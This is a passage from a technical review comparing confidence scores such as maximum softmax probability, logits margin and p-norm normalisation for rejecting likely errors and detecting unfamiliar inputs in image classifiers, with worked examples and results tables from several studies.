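Suppose there are four right predictions with MSPs of 0.99, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85, and two wrong ones with MSPs of 0.88 and 0.62. Of the eight pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.85 and 0.88), so the true AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Two programs evaluate this ranking with evenly spaced thresholds:

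- The MSP program uses thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The predictions at 0.85 and 0.88 fall in the same interval, so the one misordered pair counts as half right, and AUROC comes out as 0.94.
- The D_β program spaces its own parameter γ evenly, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Since D_β rejects when MSP is below 1/(1 + γ), the thresholds on MSP are 1, 0.8, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5. All four right predictions now share an interval with the error at 0.88, and AUROC comes out as 0.75.

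The ranking is the same in both cases, and neither answer is correct. A real evaluation would use a much finer grid, but real networks can make the problem worse because their scores are bunched near 1. When the average MSP is 0.98, as in *ShiftGuard*, most predictions fall into the last few intervals of a grid spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

Cattelan and Silva avoided the problem by using scikit-learn, a standard Python library that tries every observed score as a threshold. They also adapted its code to calculate risk-coverage curves.

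A coarse grid can also affect which operating threshold is chosen. *ShiftGuard* tests 21 candidate thresholds per score and keeps those that statistically guarantee an error rate below a target. With a target of 10 per cent, entropy accepted 93.97 per cent of the test images and MSP 93.65 per cent. The two scores rank the images almost identically, so this gap is probably due to where the candidate thresholds fell.

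### False differences from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can turn different softmax probabilities into exact ties. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24. Any probability within 2^−25 of 1 is therefore stored as exactly 1. If the runner-up is the only serious rival, 1 − p_1 is about exp(−m), where m is the logits margin, so MSP becomes 1 once m reaches 25 × log 2, or 17.3. Other formats reach this point sooner or later:

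| Number format | Logits margin at which MSP rounds to 1 |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 6.2 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 8.3 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 17.3 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 37.4 |

The 16-bit formats, commonly used to save memory and time, also produce ties at lower confidence. Between one half and 1, bfloat16 has steps of 1/256, so predictions in that range have only 128 possible values below 1.

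Rounding affects some scores more than others. Suppose two predictions have logits margins of 18 and 20, and all but the top two classes have negligible probability. In single precision, both predictions get an MSP of 1, a softmax margin of 1 and a negative Gini index of 0. The logits margin still separates them, and so does negative entropy, at about −2.7 × 10^−7 and −4.1 × 10^−8, because computers represent numbers near zero with much finer spacing than numbers near 1. An evaluation could therefore show the logits margin or negative entropy beating MSP on very confident predictions, even though all three would rank those predictions in the same order in exact arithmetic.

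Ties among the most confident predictions matter most for AURC, and what they do to it depends on how the program orders tied predictions.

Rounding is unlikely to explain MSP's poor result on EfficientNet-V2-XL, because rounding to 1 happens when confidence is very high, and that network tends to be underconfident.

One remedy is to convert the logits to double precision before applying the softmax, although this can't recover digits that the logits themselves have already lost. Another is to replace MSP with its log odds, calculated directly from the logits:

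log(p_1 / (1 − p_1)) = z_1 − log(exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)).

This rises with MSP, so it gives the same ranking, but it doesn't level off as MSP approaches 1. Entropy needs a different precaution because a very small probability can round to 0, whose logarithm is undefined. *ShiftGuard* replaces any probability below 10^−15 with 10^−15 inside the logarithm.

On a task with two classes, MSP, the softmax margin, the logits margin, negative entropy and the negative Gini index must all have the same AUROC and AURC. If an evaluation program reports different values for them, the difference comes from a fault in the program or from the number format.

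## Why the best score depends on training, and what rescaling the logits changes

Cattelan and Silva found that tuned versions of the scores considerably outperform MSP on 58 of their 84 ImageNet classifiers. On the other 26, MSP is already about as good as anything they tried. The untuned logits margin also beats MSP on 58 classifiers, but not exactly the same 58. On MNASNet 0.5, for example, the untuned logits margin does worse than MSP, yet tuning lowers NAURC from 0.224 to 0.201. The classifiers that gain from tuning tend to be underconfident, probably in large part because of label smoothing during training.

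### Underconfident networks

Cattelan and Silva started from the guess that poor rankings come from overconfidence. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger, which raises MSP without changing the prediction. They expected very large logits to mark the inputs where a network had overfitted, so that dividing the logits by their size would move likely errors down the ranking.

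The results contradicted the idea that overconfidence causes poor ranking. Classifiers that give many predictions a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.999 mostly rank correct predictions above incorrect ones well already, and tuning hardly helps them. Classifiers with few such predictions tend to rank poorly and improve easily with tuning. EfficientNet-V2-XL and Wide ResNet-50-2, which both rank poorly by MSP, are right more often than their MSPs indicate.

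Whether underconfidence spoils a ranking depends on where the missing probability goes. Suppose a thousand-class network gives one photograph a probability of 0.60 for "zebra" and 0.01 for the runner-up, and spreads the remaining 0.39 over 998 implausible classes. It gives another photograph 0.70 for "wolf" and 0.30 for "husky". MSP ranks the wolf higher. If the 0.39 is an effect of training that has nothing to do with the zebra photograph, this order is wrong. The logits margin ignores the 998 classes and ranks the zebra far higher (4.09 against 0.85).

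Cross-entropy loss penalises misplaced probability, so a network trained and selected to minimise it should have little of this kind of error. Cattelan and Silva point out that such a network could learn a good temperature during training. But developers usually choose training recipes for accuracy, which doesn't depend on how much probability the losing classes get. Cattelan and Silva suspected that techniques that soften the training labels, such as label smoothing, contribute to the error, but they left the question open.

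### How label smoothing affects the max logit

Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing with strength α moves a little of that probability to all C classes equally. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. For an example with label y, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log p_y − (α/C) (log p_1 + … + log p_C).

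The technique often improves accuracy a little, and it is so common on ImageNet that papers don't always mention it. Xia and colleagues found it in PyTorch's training recipes and in the published training code for EfficientNet, EfficientNet-V2, Swin and ConvNeXt. The logits margin beats MSP on all four of these model families.

Label smoothing harms MSP's ranking of predictions, which Xia and colleagues trace to real networks fitting some inputs much better than others. If the predicted class has true probability q, a network that fit the smoothed targets perfectly would output (1 − α)q + α/C. This rises with q, so MSP would be lower for confident predictions but would still rank predictions in the best possible order.

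Their argument compares the gradients of the two losses. Let q_k be the true probability of class k for some input. Averaged over the labels that the input could have, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k is

- p_k − q_k with ordinary training
- p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/C with label smoothing.

Subtracting one from the other leaves αq_k − α/C, which is the extra gradient that label smoothing adds. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, q_k is the chance that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error, and the extra gradient on the max logit is

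α(1 − P_error) − α/C.

The −α/C part is the same for every class, so it shifts all the logits together and the softmax cancels it. The other part grows with the chance that the prediction is correct. If two predictions have the same MSP but one has a 5 per cent chance of error and the other 60 per cent, then with α = 0.1 this part is 0.095 for the safer prediction and 0.04 for the riskier one. Label smoothing therefore pushes down the safer prediction's max logit more than twice as strongly, so the riskier prediction's confidence rises relative to the safer one's.

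The push on the other logits can make this worse. Suppose the runner-up in the riskier prediction is the class with the 60 per cent chance. Label smoothing then pushes the runner-up's logit down more than the predicted class's (0.06 against 0.04). This widens the gap between them and makes the network more confident in a prediction that is probably wrong.

The same thing happens with a single definite label. The extra gradient on the max logit is α − α/C if the network's current prediction matches the label and −α/C if it doesn't. Apart from the −α/C shift common to all logits, label smoothing lowers the max logit only on training examples that the network gets right.

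This argument shows only which way training pushes the logits. It doesn't prove where they end up, or that the effect carries over to new images, so it needs evidence from trained networks.

### Training runs with and without label smoothing

Xia and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer) and a DeepLabV3+ network that classifies every pixel in the Cityscapes street scenes. They changed only α between runs. On ImageNet, they used 10,000 of the validation images for tuning and the other 40,000 for evaluation.

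Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks accepted all or nearly all predictions. At lower coverage, the networks trained with it did worse than those trained without it, and stronger smoothing did more damage. To keep error on ImageNet at or below 1 per cent, every smoothed network would have had to reject almost all predictions. In one street scene, the Cityscapes networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of the pavement for road. The network trained without smoothing was uncertain about those pixels, while the smoothed one was extremely confident.

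Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100 photographs, film reviews and two sets of customer records gave the same result, though the effect was weaker on the customer records. The reviews and customer records have only two classes each, so MSP and the logits margin rank their predictions identically. These experiments are noisy, but if the effect on the two-class data is real, label smoothing can harm a ranking in a way that switching from MSP to the logits margin would not fix.

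The most direct evidence for the gradient argument comes from comparing test predictions with the same MSP. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions had higher max logits on average than right ones, while in the ResNet-50 trained without it, the averages were about equal. The vision transformer and the Cityscapes network showed the same pattern less clearly, mostly among predictions with a high MSP.

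This helps explain why the untuned max logit did so badly on EfficientNet-V2-XL. Among predictions with equal MSP, max logit ranks the ones with the highest logits first, and on a smoothed network those are more likely to be wrong. Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because max logit also came last on VGG16, where MSP works well. If the height of the logits is unrelated to correctness at a given MSP, as in the unsmoothed ResNet-50, it only adds noise to the ranking.

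### Two explanations that fit together

Xia and colleagues consider the underconfidence explanation incomplete for two reasons. First, it conflates two meanings of "underconfidence", low confidence on average, which affects calibration, and low confidence in particular correct predictions, which affects the ranking. Second, explaining better ranking requires a difference between right and wrong predictions, and "too much probability on unlikely classes" doesn't provide one by itself.

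Both objections are fair, but the two accounts are more alike than the objections imply. Suppose a thousand-class network makes two predictions, L and M, each with an MSP of 0.8. The top two logits are 10 and 8.41 for L and 12 and 10.59 for M, and all the other logits are zero.

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 10 | 12 |
| MSP | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the 998 other classes together | 3.6% | 0.5% |
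| Logits margin | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On a network trained with label smoothing, L is more likely to be right, because its max logit is lower at the same MSP. It also has more probability on the implausible classes, because its top logits exceed theirs by less. So when label smoothing holds down the max logits of likely correct predictions, it also produces the kind of underconfidence that Cattelan and Silva describe. The logits margin ranks L first and recovers some of what was lost.

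Other parts of modern training recipes may matter too. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion, so it also softens the targets. Xia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it harmed misclassification detection, as do Cattelan and Silva. Xia and colleagues left mixup and the related CutMix out of their runs to isolate label smoothing, so they didn't measure how much harm mixup does or what happens when a recipe combines it with label smoothing, as many do. They also didn't check the recipe of every classifier in the earlier studies. If the four MNASNets were trained with label smoothing at some widths and not others, that would explain why the better score alternates across them, but neither paper establishes this.

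A possible counterexample comes from Galil and colleagues, who list label smoothing among the training techniques of some vision transformers that rank very well. Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and code for those models and found no sign of label smoothing.

### Two ways to fit a temperature

If a network puts too much probability on implausible classes, one remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature T below 1. At T = 0.5, the zebra's MSP rises from 0.60 to 0.999 and the wolf's from 0.70 to 0.84, so the zebra now ranks first. As T falls further, the MSP ranking approaches that of the logits margin.

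Someone with labelled data that the network hasn't trained on can choose T in two ways:

- The likelihood fit picks the T that minimises the average of −log p_y on the labelled data. This is the standard method for calibration.
- The AURC fit picks the T that gives the lowest AURC. Cattelan and Silva propose it for selective classification.

AURC changes in jumps as predictions swap places in the confidence ranking, so the usual gradient methods can't minimise it. Cattelan and Silva instead tried every temperature from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The best temperature was generally below 1.

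The two fits can give very different results. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the AURC fit lowered the NAURC of MSP from 0.440 to 0.196, while the likelihood fit lowered it only to 0.351. The likelihood depends on the size of the probabilities as well as their order, so the likelihood fit penalises the overconfidence that can result from a temperature low enough to make the probabilities of implausible classes negligible. On VGG16, the likelihood fit made negative entropy slightly worse, raising its NAURC from 0.197 to 0.206.

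In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) tested much higher temperatures on ten small CIFAR-10 networks of an unusual design, trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to about 15 reduced the AUROC of the softmax margin from 0.841 to 0.789, and raising it to 30 reduced it to 0.784. At such high temperatures the softmax margin ranks predictions almost exactly as the logits margin does, so the logits margin would probably have scored about 0.78 on these networks, clearly worse than the softmax margin at T = 1. That fits the pattern on ImageNet, where the logits margin performs best on networks trained with softened labels.

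### p-norm normalisation

A single temperature rescales every input's logits by the same amount. Cattelan and Silva's other method gives each input its own scale. It subtracts the mean μ from the logits and divides the result by its p-norm:

z′ = (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + … + |v_C|^p)^(1/p).

For the cat photograph, with logits (2, 1, 0), subtracting the mean gives (1, 0, −1). With p = 5, the norm is 1.15 and the normalised max logit is 0.87. Logits of (20, 10, 0) would give the same value, because the norm grows in proportion to the logits. Any of the six scores can use the normalised logits. The four that involve a softmax (MSP, softmax margin, negative entropy and negative Gini index) also need a temperature, so they have two settings to tune, while max logit and logits margin have only p.

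Subtracting the mean logit removes the arbitrary offset that affects the raw max logit, so the method also works when only the softmax probabilities are available. This step changes little for most of the 84 classifiers, but it helps considerably for the few whose mean logit is far from zero.

The norm works much like a low temperature. Cattelan and Silva show that MSP at temperature T can be written as

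MSP = (exp(z_1) / ‖exp(z)‖_(1/T))^(1/T).

Temperature-scaled MSP gives the same ranking as exponentiating the logits, dividing the resulting values by their p-norm with p = 1/T, and taking the largest. Raising p has the same kind of effect as lowering T, because high powers make the largest terms account for most of the sum.

The difference comes from the exponential. After the mean is subtracted, most logits in a thousand-class network are close to zero. Each of these adds about exp(0) = 1 to the softmax sum, which amounts to hundreds in total, but only about 0^p, or almost nothing, to the p-norm sum. The p-norm can therefore make implausible classes negligible without a setting so extreme that it does the same to plausible alternatives. In the tuned p-norm for EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together have 0.024 times the runner-up's weight, compared with about twice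 its weight in the ordinary softmax.

Normalisation also treats high logits differently. When only the top two matter, the normalised max logit is

1 / (1 + (z_2/z_1)^p)^(1/p),

with the mean already subtracted. It depends on the ratio of the top two logits, whereas the logits margin depends on their difference. A gap of 2 counts for more between 8 and 6 than between 12 and 10. For predictions L and M, which have the same MSP, the normalised max logits at p = 5 are 0.932 and 0.918. M has the higher raw max logit and gets the lower confidence.

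Xia and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all the logits are positive and not all equal, adding the same positive amount to each leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the normalised max logit. The proof doesn't apply directly to Cattelan and Silva's method, which subtracts the mean logit and so cancels the added amount. In practice, though, the low logits vary little between inputs, and mainly the top few rise together, which barely changes the mean of a thousand logits. In Xia and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, the normalised max logit generally fell as the raw max logit rose among predictions with similar MSPs.

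This correction suits a smoothed network because its errors have higher max logits than its correct predictions at equal MSP. On all three main networks, normalisation brought the risk-coverage curve of the smoothed version close to that of the unsmoothed one. It made little difference to the unsmoothed versions, where the max logit adds no information about errors once MSP is known. In some street scenes, large misclassified areas still had high confidence after normalisation.

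The method can fail when there are few classes. With two classes, subtracting the mean leaves m/2 and −m/2, where m is the logits margin. The normalised max logit is then 2^(−1/p) for every input, so it can't rank inputs by confidence. With three classes, a very low logit can dominate the norm because the formula uses absolute values. At p = 5, lowering the last logit of (3, 0, 0) to −9 cuts the normalised max logit from 0.99 to 0.69, even though it makes a rival class less plausible. This matters much less in a network with a thousand classes. In the smoothed ResNet-50, fewer than ten of the largest logits dominated the sum.

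### Results after tuning

Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores on the 5,000 labelled images they set aside. They tried only a few whole numbers up to 10 for p. The table gives the resulting NAURC on EfficientNet-V2-XL, where the untuned scores ranged from 0.194 to 0.768.

| Score | Temperature, likelihood fit | Temperature, AURC fit | p-norm normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.173 |
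| Softmax margin | 0.314 | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| Max logit | no effect | no effect | **0.169** |
| Logits margin | no effect | no effect | 0.173 |
| Negative entropy | 0.430 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Negative Gini index | 0.352 | 0.196 | 0.173 |

After normalisation, all six scores are within 0.004 of each other, and max logit moves from last place to first. No temperature-scaled score beat the untuned logits margin (0.194), as expected, because a low temperature only moves the other scores towards it.

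With normalised max logit, EfficientNet-V2-XL can accept 55 per cent of the images at an error rate of 2 per cent, whereas with MSP its error rate never falls below 5 per cent at any coverage. Before tuning, some of the 84 classifiers were worse choices for selective classification than less accurate ones, but tuning makes the order by AURC almost the same as the order by accuracy.

On VGG16, tuning left MSP's NAURC at 0.184, while normalised max logit was worse at 0.202. On AlexNet, normalised max logit would have raised NAURC from 0.223 to 0.240. Normalisation removes the overall size of an input's logits, and that size seems useful on networks like these.

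Label smoothing is unlikely to be the only reason that normalisation works. In two smaller experiments, Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned an EfficientNet-V2-XL on photographs of cats and dogs, both with cross-entropy loss and no mention of softened labels. Normalisation helped in both cases. The EfficientNet may have kept some effect of its earlier training, but the VGG19 was trained from scratch.

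### Labelled data and the fallback to MSP

Normalisation makes some classifiers worse, so an operator needs to fall back to MSP in those cases, which is how the average positive gain is calculated. The next table shows how this gain depends on the number of labelled images, with two simpler options at the bottom.

| Average positive gain over MSP | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
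| Normalised max logit | **0.069** | **0.068** | **0.067** |
| Normalised MSP | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Normalised negative Gini index | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Normalised negative entropy | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Normalised softmax margin | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Normalised logits margin | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| MSP, temperature with AURC fit | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Untuned logits margin | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

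With 5,000 images, the choice of score hardly matters once the logits are normalised. With 500, or one image for every two classes, the scores that need a temperature as well as p do worse, because a finer search on less data is more likely to pick a setting that only suits those images. Normalised max logit loses almost nothing, and on CIFAR-100 fewer than 100 images were enough to tune it. At 500 images, even the untuned logits margin has a slightly larger average gain than MSP with a fitted temperature.

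p doesn't need to be tuned for each classifier either. Fixing it at 5 or 6 for all of them gives normalised max logit an average gain of 0.068, compared with 0.069 when p is tuned for each one. At p = 2, the ordinary Euclidean length, the gain is only 0.015. The labelled images are mostly useful for deciding whether to normalise at all.

That decision does need labels, or some other knowledge of the network. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't show whether switching from the top score to the margin between the top two will help. The proof uses predictions whose top scores and margins are unrelated, with half of the predictions right. The right predictions are the half with the largest margins in the first version, and the half with the highest top scores in the second. The scores are the same in both versions, but accepting the half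 with the largest margins gives 100 per cent accuracy in the first and 50 per cent in the second. The same construction works for any two scores that would accept different predictions.

The proof rules out only a guarantee based on unlabelled scores, so there can still be useful clues. Evidence from ImageNet suggests that normalisation or the logits margin will probably help if the developers used label smoothing or if few predictions have an MSP close to 1.

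### The cost to calibration, and the gap that remains

Tuning for the best ranking doesn't give trustworthy probabilities. On the ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva report an expected calibration error of 0.131 for untuned MSP and 0.030 with the likelihood fit. The error is 0.104 with the AURC fit and 0.108 with normalised MSP, with a lot of variation. Some underconfident networks become overconfident after the change. Normalised max logit also lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't meant as a probability. An operator who needs both a ranking and a probability can use normalised max logit to decide which predictions to accept and report MSP with the likelihood fit as the probability, since neither changes the predicted class.

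Rabanser and Papernot measure the gap between a classifier and ideal selection, which is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at each coverage minus the accuracy the classifier achieves. On their three CIFAR-100 networks (a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-50), ordinary temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left this gap largely unchanged.

This doesn't conflict with the large gains on EfficientNet-V2-XL. Rabanser and Papernot trained these networks with ordinary cross-entropy, which leaves little for rescaling to fix, according to Xia and colleagues. Rabanser and Papernot also used temperature scaling to calibrate the networks, and didn't try to minimise AURC. They warn against more flexible calibration methods that rescale each class separately, citing experiments in which these methods made AUROC worse.

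Even after normalisation, EfficientNet-V2-XL's best NAURC is 0.169, well short of a perfect ranking. To reduce ranking errors further, Rabanser and Papernot suggest both averaging several networks and using a separate model to predict errors from the network's internal features.

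## Performance on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier receives inputs unlike its training data. For example, a wildlife camera may be moved to a new forest, or it may photograph an animal that isn't among the classifier's classes. The best score depends on the kind of change and on whether the aim is to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs.

### Three different tasks

Liang and colleagues separate errors on ordinary inputs from errors with two other causes. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to known classes, like a photograph of a cat in fog. With an unknown class, the right answer isn't available at all. A classifier that knows only cats, dogs and foxes gets every photograph of a rabbit wrong. This gives three tasks:

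- Error detection under covariate shift: right predictions on altered inputs should score higher than wrong ones.
- Unknown-class detection, usually called out-of-distribution detection: inputs from known classes should score higher than inputs from unknown ones, even if the classifier gets the known ones wrong.
- Joint rejection: right predictions should score higher than all wrong ones, whatever caused the error.

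A score can be good at the second task and poor at the others. Suppose two scores rank the same eight photographs, six from known classes (four right, two wrong) and two from unknown classes:

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Order, most confident first | right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, unknown, unknown | right, right, right, right, unknown, wrong, unknown, wrong |
| AUROC, known against unknown classes | **1.00** | 0.75 |
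| AUROC, right against wrong, known classes only | 0.38 | **1.00** |
| AURC, all eight photographs | 0.37 | **0.18** |

The first score detects unknown classes perfectly but separates correct from incorrect predictions on known classes worse than chance. An operator who accepts the four highest-scoring photographs gets two errors with the first score and none with the second.

Liang and colleagues found that a score can be better at detecting unfamiliar classes but worse at choosing which predictions to reject. They tested EVA, a large vision transformer that is 88.8 per cent accurate on ImageNet, on a mix of ImageNet photographs and photographs of objects outside its thousand classes. ViM, a score that combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the network's internal features are, separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.765 for the logits margin. But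 when they used ViM to reject predictions, the error rate among the accepted ones rose as coverage fell, whereas with the logits margin the error rate decreased.

### Max logit and the energy score

Max logit does badly at detecting ordinary errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to detect inputs from unknown classes. They argued that large sets of classes contain many that look alike, such as breeds of dog. A photograph from a known class may fit several of these classes and split the softmax probability among them, so MSP is low even though the network recognises the animal well. The similar classes need not lower the largest logit.

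Suppose a thousand-class network receives one image of a dog that could be any of three breeds and another of an object from an unknown class that slightly resembles one known class. All logits not shown are zero.

| | Familiar dog | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logits | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 7 |
| MSP | 0.36 | **0.52** |
| Max logit | **10** | 7 |
| Energy score | **11.0** | 7.6 |

MSP gives the unknown object a higher confidence score than the dog, while max logit does the opposite. But if the probabilities are accurate, the network names the right breed only 36 per cent of the time, so a system meant to avoid errors should probably reject the dog too. Max logit ignores the similar classes, which makes it better at detecting unknown classes but worse at detecting misclassifications.

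The last row of the table shows the energy score, which is also commonly used to detect unknown classes. It is the log-sum-exp of the logits, signed so that higher values mean more confidence. Log MSP therefore equals max logit minus energy.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to explain how the scores differ. If a losing class's logit rises while the largest logit stays the same, energy rises, MSP falls and max logit doesn't change. Support for other classes therefore makes an input look more familiar under energy but less familiar under MSP. Energy, like max logit, also depends on the arbitrary offset of the logits.

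If the argument about similar classes is right, max logit and energy should gain most when there are many classes, and some evidence supports this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write that max logit and MSP often perform similarly on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that max logit can do substantially better on ImageNet. Kalita and Singh tested fourteen CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-100 images. MSP and energy were practically tied, with AUROCs of 0.890 and 0.889 on the house numbers and 0.853 each on CIFAR-100.

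### The best detector of unknown classes varies between networks

Max logit and energy aren't always the better choice, even when there are many classes. Shijo and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks on six collections of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes. They report AUROC and the false positive rate at 95 per cent (FPR95), the share of unknown-class images accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of known-class images. A lower FPR95 is better. The table gives AUROC first and FPR95 second, both in per cent and averaged over the six collections.

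| Network | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | **75.7** / **77.8** | 74.8 / 80.3 | 73.9 / 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6 / 75.0 | 83.2 / 66.4 | **83.6** / **64.3** |
| EfficientNetV2 | **81.9** / 56.8 | 79.1 / **55.9** | 76.0 / 63.7 |
| ViT | **85.9** / 45.2 | 83.2 / **39.9** | 81.4 / 40.9 |
| Swin | **83.7** / 54.2 | 83.6 / **47.9** | 82.2 / 48.7 |
| Eva02 | **88.0** / 40.9 | 87.6 / 36.6 | 86.9 / **34.8** |

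MSP has the best AUROC of the three on every network except MobileNetV3, but the best FPR95 only on ResNet-50d. The similar-classes argument may explain this. FPR95 depends on how the least confident familiar images compare with the unknown ones. MSP gives ambiguous familiar images low scores, so the threshold has to be very low to accept 95 per cent of all familiar images, and it then accepts many unknown images too.

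Shijo and colleagues also looked at individual positions in the sorted list of logits. In an Eva network, the second-largest logit hardly separated known from unknown classes, but the 190th and 900th largest did so about as well as the largest. The useful positions differed between networks, as did whether it was better to add the other logits to the largest or subtract them from it. Subtracting worked better on ResNet-50d, while adding worked better on MobileNetV3. Their method uses artificial unfamiliar examples to choose the positions and signs for each network. It raised the average AUROC to 86.9 per cent, from 82.1 for MSP and 81.9 for max logit.

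Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a wider comparison of 22 scores, on a VGG-13 trained from scratch with three methods and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet). They grouped the unfamiliar data sets as near, mid or far by how much these differed from the training data.

On VGG-13, energy and max logit were most consistently among the best scores for near data. As the data became less familiar, scores based on the network's internal features did best, although energy remained competitive on mid data. The comparison also included entropy and a score that ranks inputs the same way as the Gini index, but neither was among the most frequent leaders. On the vision transformer, no family of scores led throughout. Max logit was among the leaders on some near data, but the best scores for mid and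 far data were mostly ones that measure how badly a simple model of the training features reconstructs a new input.

One proposed explanation for the decline of energy and max logit on VGG-13 is the length of the feature vector. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so a longer vector generally gives a larger top logit, even if it points in an unusual direction. A very strange image with an unusually long feature vector can therefore get a high score.

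Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned a temperature for the logit-based scores on ordinary validation data, which limits how far these results apply to untuned scores. They did not test the logits margin. They call energy and max logit "margin-based", but neither score subtracts the second-largest logit.

Training affects detection even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2026 experiment by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, who applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe. Average detection improved with accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation such as mixup.

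### Mixtures of ordinary, corrupted and unknown images

Liang and colleagues tested joint rejection directly. They combined three sets of images:

- the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images
- ImageNet-C, the same images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at medium severity, 950,000 in all
- OpenImage-O, 17,256 natural photographs from unknown classes.

The table gives AURC in per cent for EVA on four mixtures.

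| Score | Ordinary only | With corrupted | With unknown classes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits margin | **2.39** | **4.77** | **11.7** | **5.43** |
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| Negative Gini index | 3.40 | 6.00 | 12.6 | 6.61 |
| Negative entropy | 4.04 | 7.00 | 13.4 | 7.61 |
| Max logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

The logits margin performs best of these six scores on every mixture, and their order hardly changes from one mixture to another. The geometric margin, which also uses the last layer's weights, performs almost identically. The high figures in the third column are partly unavoidable because unknown classes make up about a quarter of that mixture, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 6.6 per cent.

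The margin leads MSP by 0.99 points on ordinary images, 1.16 with corrupted images and 0.9 with unknown classes, so most of its lead doesn't come from the shift. MSP seems to have a problem on this network whatever the images, much as it did on EfficientNet-V2-XL. The last column also provides little evidence about unknown classes, because they make up less than 2 per cent of that mixture and corrupted images make up 93 per cent.

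The gap between the logits margin and MSP is largest at low coverage, when only the most confident predictions are accepted. Averaged over all coverages up to 10 per cent, the error rate on ordinary images is 0.16 per cent with the logits margin and 3.20 per cent with MSP. With unknown classes added, these rates rise to 1.04 and 13.1 per cent.

Three other networks, all about 86 per cent accurate, gave more mixed results. On ordinary images the logits margin was again the best of the six scores on each of them. With corrupted images added, it led on ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, but on VOLO the Gini index (9.55) and MSP (9.59) were slightly ahead of it (9.72). For the mixture of ordinary and unknown-class images, AURC in per cent was:

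| Score | ConvNeXt | ResNeXt | VOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits margin | 11.8 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| MSP | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Negative Gini index | **11.3** | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Negative entropy | 11.6 | 13.9 | **12.4** |
| Max logit | 13.2 | **11.9** | 13.8 |
| Energy | 14.6 | 13.2 | 14.3 |

A different score is best on each of the three networks, and the logits margin is best on none. But averaged over coverages up to 10 per cent, the margin's error rate is lower than MSP's on all three: 0.58 against 5.86 per cent on ConvNeXt, 0.59 against 7.44 on ResNeXt, and 1.30 against 2.54 on VOLO. So the margin is good at keeping unknown classes out of the most confident predictions, but it loses part of that advantage as coverage rises.

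Cattelan and Silva also tested their classifiers on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs gathered in much the same way as the original. The gains from p-norm normalisation largely carried over, using settings tuned on ordinary ImageNet images. This suggests an operator doesn't need labelled examples of these kinds of shift to benefit from normalisation.

### Wildlife photographs, reviews and small images

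The shifts in ImageNet-C are artificial, but Liang and colleagues also used two data sets with natural shifts. For each one, they used the classifier that led a public ranking for that data set. iWildCam has photographs from wildlife cameras, and its shifted part comes from cameras in new places. The Amazon data set has product reviews with five possible ratings, and its shifted part comes from different reviewers. The table gives AURC in per cent.

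| Score | iWildCam, ordinary | iWildCam, with shifted | Amazon, ordinary | Amazon, with shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits margin | 10.2 | **10.0** | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| MSP | **10.0** | 10.1 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Negative Gini index | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| Negative entropy | 10.6 | 10.6 | **12.1** | **13.8** |
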